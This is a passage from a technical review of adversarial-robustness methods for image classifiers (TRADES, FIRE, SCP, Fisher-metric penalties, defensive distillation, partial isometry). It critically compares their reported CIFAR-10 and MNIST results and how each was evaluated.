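For more than two classes, Zhang, Xing and colleagues replace φ with the cross-entropy between the clean and attacked outputs, a step they call heuristic. Later papers, including those by Picot and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, write the penalty as a KL divergence. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output. The attacker cannot change that entropy, so the same x′ maximises both the cross-entropy and the KL divergence.

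But only the cross-entropy still bounds the boundary error. It is at least ln 2, or about 0.693, whenever the predicted label changes, while the KL divergence can be close to zero, as it was for the image whose probability fell from 0.51 to 0.49. A small KL penalty therefore does not guarantee that few labels change.

### How TRADES trains, and what it gained

TRADES uses PGD to search an ℓ∞ ball around the clean image for the input whose output diverges most from the clean output. The gradient of this divergence is zero at the clean image, so TRADES first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each input value, about a quarter of one 8-bit level. On CIFAR-10 it then takes ten steps of size 0.007 within a radius of 0.031. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, whereas virtual adversarial training relies on the metric at the clean image.

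The weight β, which the TRADES paper writes as 1/λ, sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off worsens as β increases. Raising β from 1 to 2 gains about two points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 2 to 5 gains only 0.7.

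TRADES also improved on ordinary adversarial training, at least under this attack. A larger network trained with TRADES at β = 1 scored 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Madry and colleagues. Both accuracies rose, so the gain did not come only from trading one for the other. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed perturbations 11.41% longer on average to defeat it than to defeat the runner-up.

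### What the KL penalty does to each output

The KL penalty can fall in two ways. Training can move the attacked output towards the clean one, or the clean output towards the attacked one. Let z and z′ be the logits at x and x′, with output distributions p and q. Differentiating KL(p ‖ q) gives

gradient with respect to z′ = q − p,

gradient with respect to z = C(z − z′), where C = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

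The first part of the KL divergence's gradient is the gradient of a cross-entropy loss with p as the target. The second is the gradient of a squared error between logit differences, with each pair of classes j and k weighted by pⱼpₖ. In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui and colleagues (2023) call this split the decoupled KL divergence, which lets a trainer weight the two parts separately.

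C makes G small when the network is confident, and here it similarly shrinks the gradient for the clean output. Suppose that in a two-class problem the attack lowers the logit difference from 5 to 1. The gradient has magnitude 0.262 for the attacked output but only 0.027 for the clean one, so training mainly raises the attacked output. If the attack instead lowers the difference from 0.5 to −1.5, the magnitudes are about equal, at 0.440 and 0.470.

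In this uncertain case the penalty works against accuracy by lowering the clean logit difference. The ordinary loss raises that difference, but with a gradient of only 0.378. At the usual weight of β = 6, the penalty's gradient is about 7.5 times as large. The clean and attacked outputs depend on the same network weights, so the effect of an update is harder to predict, but the penalty's effect on the clean output probably contributes to the loss of clean accuracy as β grows. Virtual adversarial training avoids this effect by holding the clean output fixed when it computes the gradient.

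### Robustness that PGD overestimates

The 56.61% for TRADES was measured with 20 steps of PGD, and increasing to 1,000 steps lowered it only to 56.43%. The same network scored 81.24% under another attack, so the result depended heavily on the attack. AutoAttack did not exist yet. Picot and colleagues later trained networks of the same architecture with TRADES, and their accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.47% in one comparison and 52.12% in another. Different training settings may explain some of the gap, but accuracy normally drops by several points when a stronger attack replaces PGD.

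*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) treats inflated scores and unstable training as problems of the method itself. The form of the penalty suggests how a score could become inflated. If the attack lowers a logit difference from 5 to 1, the KL divergence is 0.280. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the differences 50 and 10, and the divergence falls to 0.000045. The penalty almost disappears, even though the scaling changes neither the predicted label at x′ nor the input's distance to the decision boundary.

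Scaling up the logits increases the penalty when the attack succeeds. If the attack lowers the logit difference from 5 to −1, the KL divergence is 1.27, and multiplying the logits by 10 raises it to 10. The penalty therefore discourages overconfidence only if the training attack finds inputs that change the predicted label, but overconfidence shrinks the gradients the attack needs to find them. If the attack misses such inputs during training, the penalty stays low although the network is still vulnerable, and a similar attack may miss them again in testing. AutoAttack's logit-ratio and gradient-free attacks are a better check for this than more steps of PGD.

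### FIRE: the squared Fisher–Rao distance

Picot and colleagues keep the structure of TRADES but replace the KL divergence with the squared Fisher–Rao distance. The FIRE loss is

−ln p_y(x) + β · max_{x′ ∈ B(x, ε)} d_FR(p(x), p(x′))².

The closed form on the sphere makes this distance cheap to compute. The training attack is again PGD, which now climbs the Fisher–Rao distance.

The change of distance matters most for outputs that have moved far. In the two-class case, the gradient of d_FR² with respect to the attacked logit difference has size 2d_FR√(q(1 − q)), where q is now the attacked probability of the first class. It almost vanishes when the network is confidently wrong, whereas the corresponding KL gradient approaches its maximum of 1. With the weights that Picot and colleagues use, 12 for FIRE and 6 for TRADES, the pushes on the attacked output compare as follows:

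| Logit difference, clean to attacked | TRADES | FIRE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 (label holds) | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| 10 to −10 (label flips) | 6.0 | 0.5 |

FIRE focuses mainly on images whose outputs are still uncertain under attack, and much less on those the network already confidently misclassifies under attack. TRADES does the opposite. This suggests that FIRE would lose less clean accuracy trying to correct confident errors, and that TRADES would reach a higher peak robust accuracy when the weight is large. The experiments below fit this pattern, although Picot and colleagues do not propose this explanation.

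### The Gaussian example

The theoretical case for FIRE rests on the two-class Gaussian problem described earlier. As the weight vector turns from the direction with the best clean accuracy to the one with the best robust accuracy, it passes through Pareto-optimal directions, none of which is better than another in both clean and robust accuracy.

Picot and colleagues trained logistic classifiers with many values of β, using 10,000 samples per class. TRADES reached much of the Pareto-optimal stretch but missed a segment containing the point with the highest average of clean and robust accuracy. FIRE covered the whole stretch.

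The missing point matters little in this example. The best average of clean and robust accuracy on the curve, calculated from the stated means and covariances, is about 49.0% (roughly 75% clean and 23% robust). Training without any penalty finds the classifier with the best clean accuracy, which already averages 48.4%. A classifier that always gives the same label scores 50% on both, so its average is higher than that of any point on the curve.

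The experiment therefore shows that the two penalties can lead to different solutions, but it is weak evidence that FIRE's solutions are better in realistic problems. It includes only one set of means and covariances, and Picot and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to future work.

Picot and colleagues also tried the squared Hellinger distance, which covered only about half of the Pareto-optimal points. They call it theoretically equivalent to the Fisher–Rao distance because both rank pairs of distributions in the same order. This equivalence applies to one image at a time, but training minimises an average over many images, which depends on how heavily each penalty weights large changes in the output relative to small ones.

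### How much of FIRE's gain is a different trade-off?

These are the CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet with 34 layers, averaged over five runs, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, matched settings | 85.84% | 50.47% | 68.15% |
| Hellinger penalty | 85.96% | 50.52% | 68.24% |
| TRADES, second comparison | 84.79% | 52.12% | 68.45% |
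| Adversarial training with early stopping | 85.64% | 51.72% | 68.68% |
| FIRE | 85.98% | 51.45% | 68.72% |

In the matched comparison, FIRE's robust accuracy is about one point higher than that of TRADES, at nearly the same clean accuracy. The standard deviations across runs are about 0.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the second TRADES result has higher robust accuracy than FIRE and lower clean accuracy, so which method ranks first on robust accuracy alone depends on which TRADES result is used.

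Linear interpolation between the two TRADES results gives a clean accuracy of about 85.2% at a robust accuracy of 51.45%. FIRE's clean accuracy is 85.98%, which leaves an advantage of about 0.8 points that the choice of trade-off does not explain. This estimate is only approximate because the two TRADES results come from different training settings.

Picot and colleagues provide a better test in an appendix, where they trained ResNet-18 networks with each penalty at weights from 0 to 50. Below 80% clean accuracy, the two methods performed about equally well. Above 80%, FIRE had up to one percentage point more clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. TRADES reached a higher peak robust accuracy (44.21%, against 43.57% for FIRE), but its clean accuracy at that peak was lower (78.69%, against 81.23%). The curves average only two runs per setting, and they support a small advantage for FIRE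 when clean accuracy is high, not a general one.

It is less clear that FIRE's advantage comes from the geometry. For small movements, the KL divergence is about ½d_FR², so TRADES's weight of 6 on KL amounts to a weight of 3 on the squared distance, while FIRE uses 12. The squared Hellinger distance, as Picot and colleagues define it, is about ¼d_FR². If they also gave it a weight of 12, its penalty for small movements would be as strong as that of TRADES. This would fit its CIFAR-10 results, which are almost identical to those of TRADES. Part of FIRE's gain may therefore come from a penalty that is four times as strong for small movements. Running the Hellinger penalty with a weight of 48 would test this.

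The table also shows that a good training schedule can matter as much as the penalty. Early stopping ends adversarial training before the network overfits to its training attacks. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training comes within 0.04 points of FIRE on average. Extra data matters more. With 500,000 additional images, a slightly different network and longer training, FIRE's robust accuracy rose 8.5 points to 59.97%. A competing method using the same images reached 59.69%.

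FIRE also trains faster. It took 11 hours, compared with almost 14 for TRADES in the matched comparison and 42 for the method with early stopping. Picot and colleagues presume that FIRE is faster than TRADES because its loss needs five operations and the KL divergence needs six. This is hard to believe, since those operations involve ten probabilities per image, while each training step runs a large network many times. A difference in the code is a more likely cause.

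On CIFAR-100, FIRE had higher clean accuracy than TRADES (61.03% against 59.62%) and higher robust accuracy (26.42% against 25.89%). This is probably the best single result in FIRE's favour, because trading one kind of accuracy for the other cannot raise both.

### Structured Confidence Perturbation

Wei and colleagues again use the leading Fisher eigenvector in training. They object to pseudo-attacks, which don't change the predicted label, because they think these also leave the shape of the output distribution largely intact. But on an image whose margin is larger than ε, every perturbation that raises the loss is a pseudo-attack, so any method will produce more of them as the network becomes more robust.

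Their main method, Structured Confidence Perturbation (SCP), works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each class's log-probability at the clean image.
2. Use the small K × K matrix to find v, the leading eigenvector of G.
3. Set the attacked image to x + ε · sign(v), with ε = 8/255.
4. Train on the clean and attacked images together, using ordinary cross-entropy with the correct labels.

SCP therefore uses geometry to choose the attack but does not penalise the distance between the clean and attacked outputs, so it is more like training on FGSM images than like TRADES or FIRE. A second method, Single Point Perturbation (SPP), takes several gradient steps to increase the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence, then trains with the same loss as SCP.

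The printed SCP algorithm has no rule for choosing between v and −v. In the earlier logistic example, at an input with a logit difference of 2, a sign step with ε = 0.1 changes the difference by 0.7. The probability of the true class falls from 0.88 to 0.79 in one direction and rises to 0.94 in the other. If the numerical routine returns an arbitrary sign, many of the "attacked" images could be easier to classify than the originals. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by checking which direction raises the loss.

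For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues report these results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Median Fisher norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
| TRADES | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| SPP | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| SCP | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

SCP beats TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy, and its lead in robust accuracy grows to almost eight points on a ResNet-50, where SCP scores 72.50%. SCP also helps against attacks generated using other networks. A DenseNet-121 trained with SCP still correctly classified 94.2% to 94.7% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 92.6% to 93.2% with TRADES.

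The main weakness is that Wei and colleagues train with perturbations of up to 8/255 per value but run AutoAttack in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. A full sign step on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the radius of the test ball. Their scores therefore don't measure robustness under the usual 8/255 test and can't be compared with the 51.45% for FIRE. The scores are respectable but not exceptional for the ℓ2 setting, since Ilyas and colleagues reported 70.90% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 2019.

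A test at 8/255 is especially important for a method with a one-step training attack, because the FGSM-trained network of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir kept almost no accuracy under PGD at that radius. SCP may avoid this failure, but the ℓ2 results cannot show whether it does.

The Fisher norms are also hard to interpret. SCP has by far the lowest median, as expected, since it trains along the leading eigenvector. But SPP has almost the same robust accuracy as SCP with a median four times as high, and TRADES is more robust than PGD although its median is twice as high. Lowering the Fisher norm is evidently not the only way to improve robustness, and more confident predictions could also have lowered SCP's median.

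Wei and colleagues' comparison of three attack objectives is similarly inconclusive. It uses the robust accuracies from the table: 62.37% with cross-entropy alone (PGD), 64.93% with KL alone (TRADES) and 70.15% with their sum (SPP). TRADES also uses a different training loss, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the attack. The printed SPP algorithm does not project the image back into the norm ball after each step. If the code also omits this projection, SPP may train on larger perturbations than the methods it is compared with.

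With a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SCP reaches 23.20% robust accuracy, slightly below SPP's 24.30%. Wei and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more plausible one is that a single step is unreliable on a network that has not yet learned the task well. The other is that so many classes make the estimate of the Fisher matrix noisy, but their algorithm sums over all the classes, so it has no sampling noise.

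### Why the norm ball remains

All these methods use output geometry to choose an attack, a penalty or both, but they still limit the attack by distance in pixel space. Virtual adversarial training uses an ℓ2 ball, and the CIFAR-10 versions of TRADES, FIRE and SCP use ℓ∞ limits of about 8/255.

Replacing the norm ball with a Fisher–Rao ball would not work as a test of robustness. The Fisher–Rao ball would contain every input whose output lies within a distance r of the clean output. If the clean output is further than r from the nearest tie between classes, no input in the ball can have a different predicted label. One could then calculate the robust accuracy from the clean outputs alone, without running an attack.

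A network could also pass by being confident, since larger logits increase the distance to a tie between classes without moving the decision boundary. The limit on the attacker therefore has to be set independently of the classifier, which is why FIRE and TRADES are compared by their scores on the same AutoAttack test.

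## Training that flattens the metric without attacks

Training can also penalise the input Fisher matrix G(x) directly, without running any attack. Ten-step adversarial training needs about ten extra forward and backward passes for each batch, so skipping the attack could reduce computation considerably. It might also make the network's robustness less dependent on one attack. Shi-Garrier and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects only against the attack and radius it uses. They add that an adversarially trained network loses accuracy under Gaussian noise faster than an undefended one.

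The most direct objective penalises the Fisher norm with a weight μ:

−ln p_y(x) + μ λ_max(G(x)).

The trace of G, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is easier to compute:

tr G = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ln pₖ‖².

The trace of G is the average squared length of the loss gradient when the label is drawn from the network's own output. With ten classes, G has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so its trace is between one and nine times the Fisher norm.

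The loss gradient also links these penalties to adversarial training. For a small ℓ2 ball,

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖,

so to first order, ℓ2 adversarial training penalises the length of the gradient. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), which studies poisoned training data, makes this connection and notes that a trace penalty controls total sensitivity, not the single worst direction.

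### Defensive distillation and the trouble with flat outputs

A penalty on G measures sensitivity only at the training images, and a network can lower the penalty by becoming more confident on them. Doubling the logits of the earlier logistic classifier lowers both the cross-entropy and the Fisher norm at the input with a margin of 1, but leaves the margin unchanged. Doubling the logits also raises the penalty for images close to the boundary, where the Fisher norm roughly quadruples, but a network that fits its training set well has few such images.

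Defensive distillation shows how misleading this kind of flatness can be. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) first train a network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature T greater than one. They use its output probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature, then set T back to 1. The second network's softmax then exponentiates values T times as large as in training.

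Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They attributed the improvement to gradients that were 10³⁰ times smaller. For a confident output, the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−g), where g is the gap between the top two logits, so widening the gap by 69 would shrink the gradient by about that much.

Defensive distillation left the decision boundary close to the images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the softmax inputs back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. On MNIST, they then produced a wrong label of their choice for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three attacks that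 always succeeded on networks trained with or without distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant that also needs no adversarial examples in training.

### Suppressing the largest eigenvalue

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, start from the penalty μλ_max(G). Because G is very large and its top eigenvalue has no explicit formula, they make two substitutions. They replace G with the K × K Fisher matrix of the output probabilities, which has 1/pₖ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then replace the largest eigenvalue of this small matrix with its trace, which gives the loss

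−ln p_y + μ Σₖ 1/pₖ.

The metric is G = J_pᵀ diag(1/pₖ) J_p, where J_p contains the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the input. The first substitution removes J_p, so the final penalty does not measure how the output responds to the input. It depends only on confidence and is smallest when all the classes are equally likely.

With two classes, the penalty is 1/(p(1 − p)) and the Fisher norm is p(1 − p)‖∇h‖². Lowering the penalty therefore raises the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher norm. The norm falls only if the logits also flatten enough for the decrease in ‖∇h‖² to outweigh this increase.

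In practice the method resembles label smoothing, which trains a network on labels that give every class some probability. Shen and colleagues discuss the resemblance. Their method smooths strongly. With ten classes and μ = 0.02, a value they use on MNIST, the loss for one image is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.31. Ordinary label smoothing would have to spread about three quarters of the label's weight evenly over all ten classes to get the same result.

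In their own tests, clean accuracy on MNIST stayed near 99%, and nine attacks from a public toolbox needed perturbations 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as before. The one-step spectral attack changed the predicted label of fewer than 10% of images even at an ℓ2 size of 6, but three one-step gradient attacks of that size changed more than 60%.

Such a large gap suggests that the defence partly disabled the spectral attack. Smoothing makes the rival classes almost equally likely, so the leading eigenvector may point away from the nearest decision boundary, as it did in one of the earlier three-class examples.

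### Penalties on the Jacobian and the loss gradient

In 2018, Hoffman and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty, the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, ‖J‖_F², which is the sum of its squared entries. When J is the Jacobian of the logits, this penalty also limits the Fisher matrix G, because tr G ≤ ½‖J‖_F². Computing the penalty exactly takes one backward pass for each of the K classes, but it can be estimated in a single pass with K‖Jᵀv‖², where v is a random unit vector with K entries. This estimate equals ‖J‖_F² on average.

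Doubling the logits quadruples this penalty, so a network cannot lower it by making the softmax overconfident. The network can still lower it by saturating its hidden units or by shrinking its logits, which, like doubling them, does not move the decision boundary.

There is a limit to how flat a useful network can be. Around any input, a piecewise linear network computes its logits as Jx + b. If J is zero, only b can separate the classes. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) shows that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, limits the length of b to some value B, so the logits of a completely flat network can differ by at most √2·B. Strong weight decay makes B small, and such a network can then barely separate the classes. In the paper's experiments, which combine a Jacobian penalty with PGD training, the Jacobians kept growing when the penalty's coefficient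 was small.

Most of the evidence for these penalties comes from weak attacks. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) penalises a Fisher information term for the network's learned features and tests this on MNIST with FGSM at ε = 0.1. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the length of the longest row of J, which is the gradient of the most sensitive output. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, this penalty improved a WideResNet's clean accuracy and its accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Updating the penalty only once every few iterations added almost no training time. But saturation can make FGSM and PGD fail, so the gains need checking with AutoAttack.

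The best evidence for training without attacks comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024). The researchers trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on unperturbed ImageNet images with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. Under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm, an ordinarily trained network scored zero, while the penalised one came close to state-of-the-art adversarial training. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images, and training it took 60% as much compute as adversarial training with three PGD steps. AutoAttack includes attacks that logit scaling cannot defeat, so this result is much harder to dismiss as gradient masking.

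*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) aims to reduce computation further. It derives a set of directions from the network's layers and penalises changes in the prediction along them, which avoids the repeated forward and backward passes of PGD.

### Partial isometry

Shi-Garrier and colleagues set a target for the metric instead of simply making it small. They start from the simplified condition described earlier, which uses G only at x. If τ is the Fisher–Rao distance from the output to the nearest tie, the condition is

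vᵀG(x)v ≤ (τ²/ε²)‖v‖² for every direction v.

This is the same as requiring the Fisher norm to be at most τ²/ε². They then strengthen the condition to equality in every sensitive direction, meaning every direction perpendicular to those with zero Fisher length. The network then preserves lengths in the sensitive directions, up to the factor τ/ε, and is insensitive to the zero-length ones, which makes it a partial isometry.

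To turn this into a penalty, let J_p now contain the derivatives of K − 1 of the probabilities, since the last one follows from the others. Let P be a square matrix for which PᵀP is the Fisher matrix of these outputs. Then G = (PJ_p)ᵀ(PJ_p), and its non-zero eigenvalues are those of the much smaller matrix PJ_pJ_pᵀPᵀ. If the K − 1 probabilities can change independently, the condition becomes

PJ_pJ_pᵀPᵀ = (τ²/ε²) I.

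The penalty is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two sides, divided by (K − 1)². Shi-Garrier and colleagues derive a closed form for P from the sphere.

If this condition held along every path out of x, the output could not reach a tie within distance ε, but the inequality alone would be enough for that. Requiring equality also raises the smaller eigenvalues, which makes the output more sensitive than the guarantee needs. Shi-Garrier and colleagues justify requiring equality by reporting that it improved robustness more in their experiments.

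One advantage of equality is that the penalty also rises when the network is too insensitive. The table compares the penalties on the same logistic classifier, with a margin of 1 in every row and ε = 1 for partial isometry.

| Logits multiplied by | Fisher norm | Shen's penalty, Σ 1/pₖ | Squared gradient of h | Isometry penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 14.3 | 6.25 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.166 | 150 | 25 | 1.81 |
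| 2 | 0.0045 | 22,028 | 100 | 2.42 |

Only the Fisher norm falls as the logits grow. All four quantities change even though the decision boundary does not move, so none of them measures robustness by itself.

On MNIST this protection against saturation was probably weak. Shi-Garrier and colleagues used ε = 5.6, the smallest ℓ2 radius that contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2, and gave the penalty a weight of 10⁻⁶. They say the weight is so small because they did not try to normalise the penalty. With the printed formula, a fully saturated output would add only about 7×10⁻⁹ to the loss, and the Frobenius norm would have to be about 810,000 for the penalty to add even 0.01. Since the penalty clearly affected training, either some eigenvalues were very large or the code scales the term differently.

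### The 2024 comparison

Shi-Garrier and colleagues first attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST with PGD in the ℓ∞ norm. Accuracy fell to 50% at a radius of 0.2 for the undefended network, 0.325 for the network trained with adversarial training and 0.4 for the one trained with partial isometry. However, the attack took 40 steps of size 0.01, so at a radius of 0.4 a pixel reaches the edge of the ball only if every step moves it in the same direction. The attack is therefore weakest at the large radii where partial isometry appears most robust.

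They also ran AutoAttack and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2, 1.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.01% | 35.70% | 10.38% |
| Partial isometry | 96.51% | 43.38% | 22.15% |
| Defensive distillation | 98.81% | 35.35% | 9.63% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.95% | 38.74% | 13.30% |
| Eigenvalue suppression | 98.84% | 1.68% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 98.98% | 73.34% | 95.43% |

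The published article gives the two radii the other way round, as 0.15 for ℓ2 and 1.5 for ℓ∞. Shi-Garrier's doctoral thesis, *Contributions à la Robustesse de l'Apprentissage Machine avec Applications à la Prédiction* (2024), reports the same results with the radii shown here. The thesis must be right, because an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5 would let an attacker replace any image with any other.

Partial isometry works best among the defences that use no attack, but adversarial training works much better and loses almost no clean accuracy. The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks was also the most robust to ℓ2 attacks, which Shi-Garrier and colleagues designed partial isometry to resist. This weakens the argument that adversarial training protects only against the attack it uses. Distillation made no useful difference, as Carlini and Wagner's work would suggest.

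The article's FIR row refers to eigenvalue suppression, the method of Shen and colleagues. Its penalty leaves out the Jacobian, which makes the method's failure less surprising. That omission does not explain why the method did so much worse than no defence, or why Shen and colleagues found an improvement with their own attacks. A different weight μ might explain some of the disagreement.

The results on CIFAR-10 look better for partial isometry. Shi-Garrier and colleagues took a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with weights from training on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10:

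| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.93% | 2.49% | 0.47% |
| Partial isometry | 76.86% | 40.17% | 39.68% |
| Defensive distillation | 84.96% | 7.54% | 3.35% |
| Jacobian penalty | 86.17% | 8.56% | 3.66% |
| Eigenvalue suppression | 89.98% | 9.74% | 4.05% |
| Adversarial training (FGSM) | 80.78% | 68.82% | 66.61% |

But doubling the attack radius lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points with partial isometry and 2.2 points with adversarial training, which suggests that the attack is weak. Shi-Garrier and colleagues generated the adversarial images by attacking a separate, undefended DenseNet-121, then tested every defence on those images instead of attacking the defended networks directly.

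Such images work well against a similar network and less well against one that has learned different features. A defence can therefore score highly just by moving the network far from its ordinary solution. Partial isometry and adversarial training also lost the most clean accuracy, which fits this explanation.

The 66.61% for adversarial training is not credible as ordinary robust accuracy either. It is higher than the best RobustBench entry in October 2020, even though the network was trained only on one-step FGSM images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 0.01% under a direct PGD attack. We therefore cannot judge how robust partial isometry is from the CIFAR-10 table, and the MNIST results under AutoAttack are better evidence.

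Although it uses no attacks, partial isometry training took almost six times as long as ordinary training on MNIST. It was still faster than adversarial training with ten PGD steps. With K classes, computing the Jacobian takes K − 1 backward passes, which is nine on MNIST and 999 on ImageNet.

Later research has more often tested related ideas than repeated this comparison. *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* uses a different isometry penalty and finds that accuracy under FGSM rises with the penalty's weight. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.8% without the penalty to 86.8% with a weight of 0.01, but fell to 79.3% with a weight of 1 and 25.4% with a weight of 10. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues cited both Fisher-based defences but used the Fisher norm to score networks instead of penalising it, and Wei and colleagues used the leading eigenvector to generate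 attacks for training.

### A Fisher–Rao norm for the weights

Yin and Ruan (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, use a quantity that sounds similar but concerns the weights. In a network with L layers, ReLU units and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits z by c^L. As c increases from 1, the loss therefore changes at the rate L⟨∂ℓ/∂z, z⟩. The squared Fisher–Rao norm is the average square of this rate over the data:

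‖W‖²_FR = L² E[⟨∂ℓ/∂z, z⟩²].

For cross-entropy, the inner product is Σₖ pₖ(zₖ − z_y). It contains no derivative with respect to the input, so the norm does not measure how far an attacker can move the output. The inner product is also close to zero whenever the network is confident and correct.

Yin and Ruan use the norm to bound Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of networks can fit random labels. Based on these bounds, they compare the gaps between logits on correctly and incorrectly classified training images. In small networks, the result of this comparison correlated with the loss of clean performance from adversarial training. The correlation was positive after 10 epochs (passes through the data) and negative after 1,000.

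LOAT, the training method built from this, adds loss terms based on the softmax outputs instead of penalising the weight norm or G. It applies them during the first epoch and the last 10 to 25 epochs of adversarial training, and reverses the sign of the main term between the two periods. The full version also pulls the outputs for clean and attacked inputs closer together. LOAT therefore still needs an attack at every training step.

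Yin and Ruan tested it under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using a WideResNet and a million generated training images. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Base method | Clean accuracy, without and with LOAT | Robust accuracy, without and with LOAT |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 88.87%, 90.67% | 59.44%, 58.74% |
| TRADES with squared error | 88.66%, 89.45% | 58.85%, 59.54% |
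| MART | 88.83%, 90.18% | 57.08%, 58.07% |

With TRADES, LOAT gains 1.8 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.7 points of robust accuracy, which may just be a different trade-off between the two. With the other two methods, both accuracies rise, and training takes less than 2% longer. The gains are useful for so little computation, but they are evidence for adjusting the outputs during a few epochs of adversarial training rather than for flattening the Fisher metric.

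## Fisher sensitivity as a score for models and a detector of attacks

Some researchers use the input Fisher matrix G to predict where an attacker will succeed, without changing the network. If this worked, one could compare networks without attacking them, or flag an attacked image as it arrives. Such studies can find a correlation between sensitivity and vulnerability, but they cannot show that lowering sensitivity would make a network safer.

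### Inputs with a larger Fisher norm are easier to fool

Zhao and colleagues plotted this relationship for 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image they computed the largest eigenvalue of G, then ran a binary search between 0 and 6 for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the label. The size of this perturbation fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the eigenvalue. They call the correlation obvious but give no coefficient.

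The logistic classifier from the earlier examples, whose weight vector has length 5, produces the same pattern. At a confident prediction with logit difference h, the Fisher norm is about 25e^(−h). The margin m is h/5, so

ln(Fisher norm) ≈ ln 25 − 5m.

Each tenfold fall in the Fisher norm adds 0.46 to the margin. The logits of this classifier are equally steep everywhere, so the whole relationship comes from confidence, and a plot of h against the margin would show it just as well. Testing whether G predicts anything that confidence does not would require comparing images with equal confidence but different Fisher norms. Zhao and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

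A correlation within one network also doesn't justify comparing the Fisher norms of different networks. Take three inputs to the logistic classifier, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from the decision boundary, and then double the logits:

| | Original logits | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher norm at distance 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| Fisher norm at distance 1 | 0.17 | 0.0045 |
| Fisher norm at distance 1.5 | 0.014 | 0.00003 |
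| Mean Fisher norm | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Mean of 1/(Fisher norm) | 26 | 10,971 |

In both columns the norm falls as the margin grows, as in the scatter plot. The two classifiers have the same decision boundary, but the second looks much more robust than the first by either average.

### Two averages that can disagree

The last two rows of the table show the scores that Zhang and colleagues proposed in June 2026 for rating whole networks. A robust network should have a low mean Fisher norm and a high mean reciprocal. They call the scores "attack-agnostic" and intend them as a diagnostic to complement attacks, not replace them.

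The mean Fisher norm depends mostly on the most sensitive images, and the mean reciprocal on the least sensitive ones. With doubled logits, the image furthest from the boundary accounts for more than 99% of the mean reciprocal. The two scores can therefore rank networks in opposite orders. For example, a network with a Fisher norm of 1 on every image scores 1 on both. A network with a norm of 10 on half the images and 0.01 on the rest has a mean norm of about 5, which is worse, and a mean reciprocal of about 50, which is much better.

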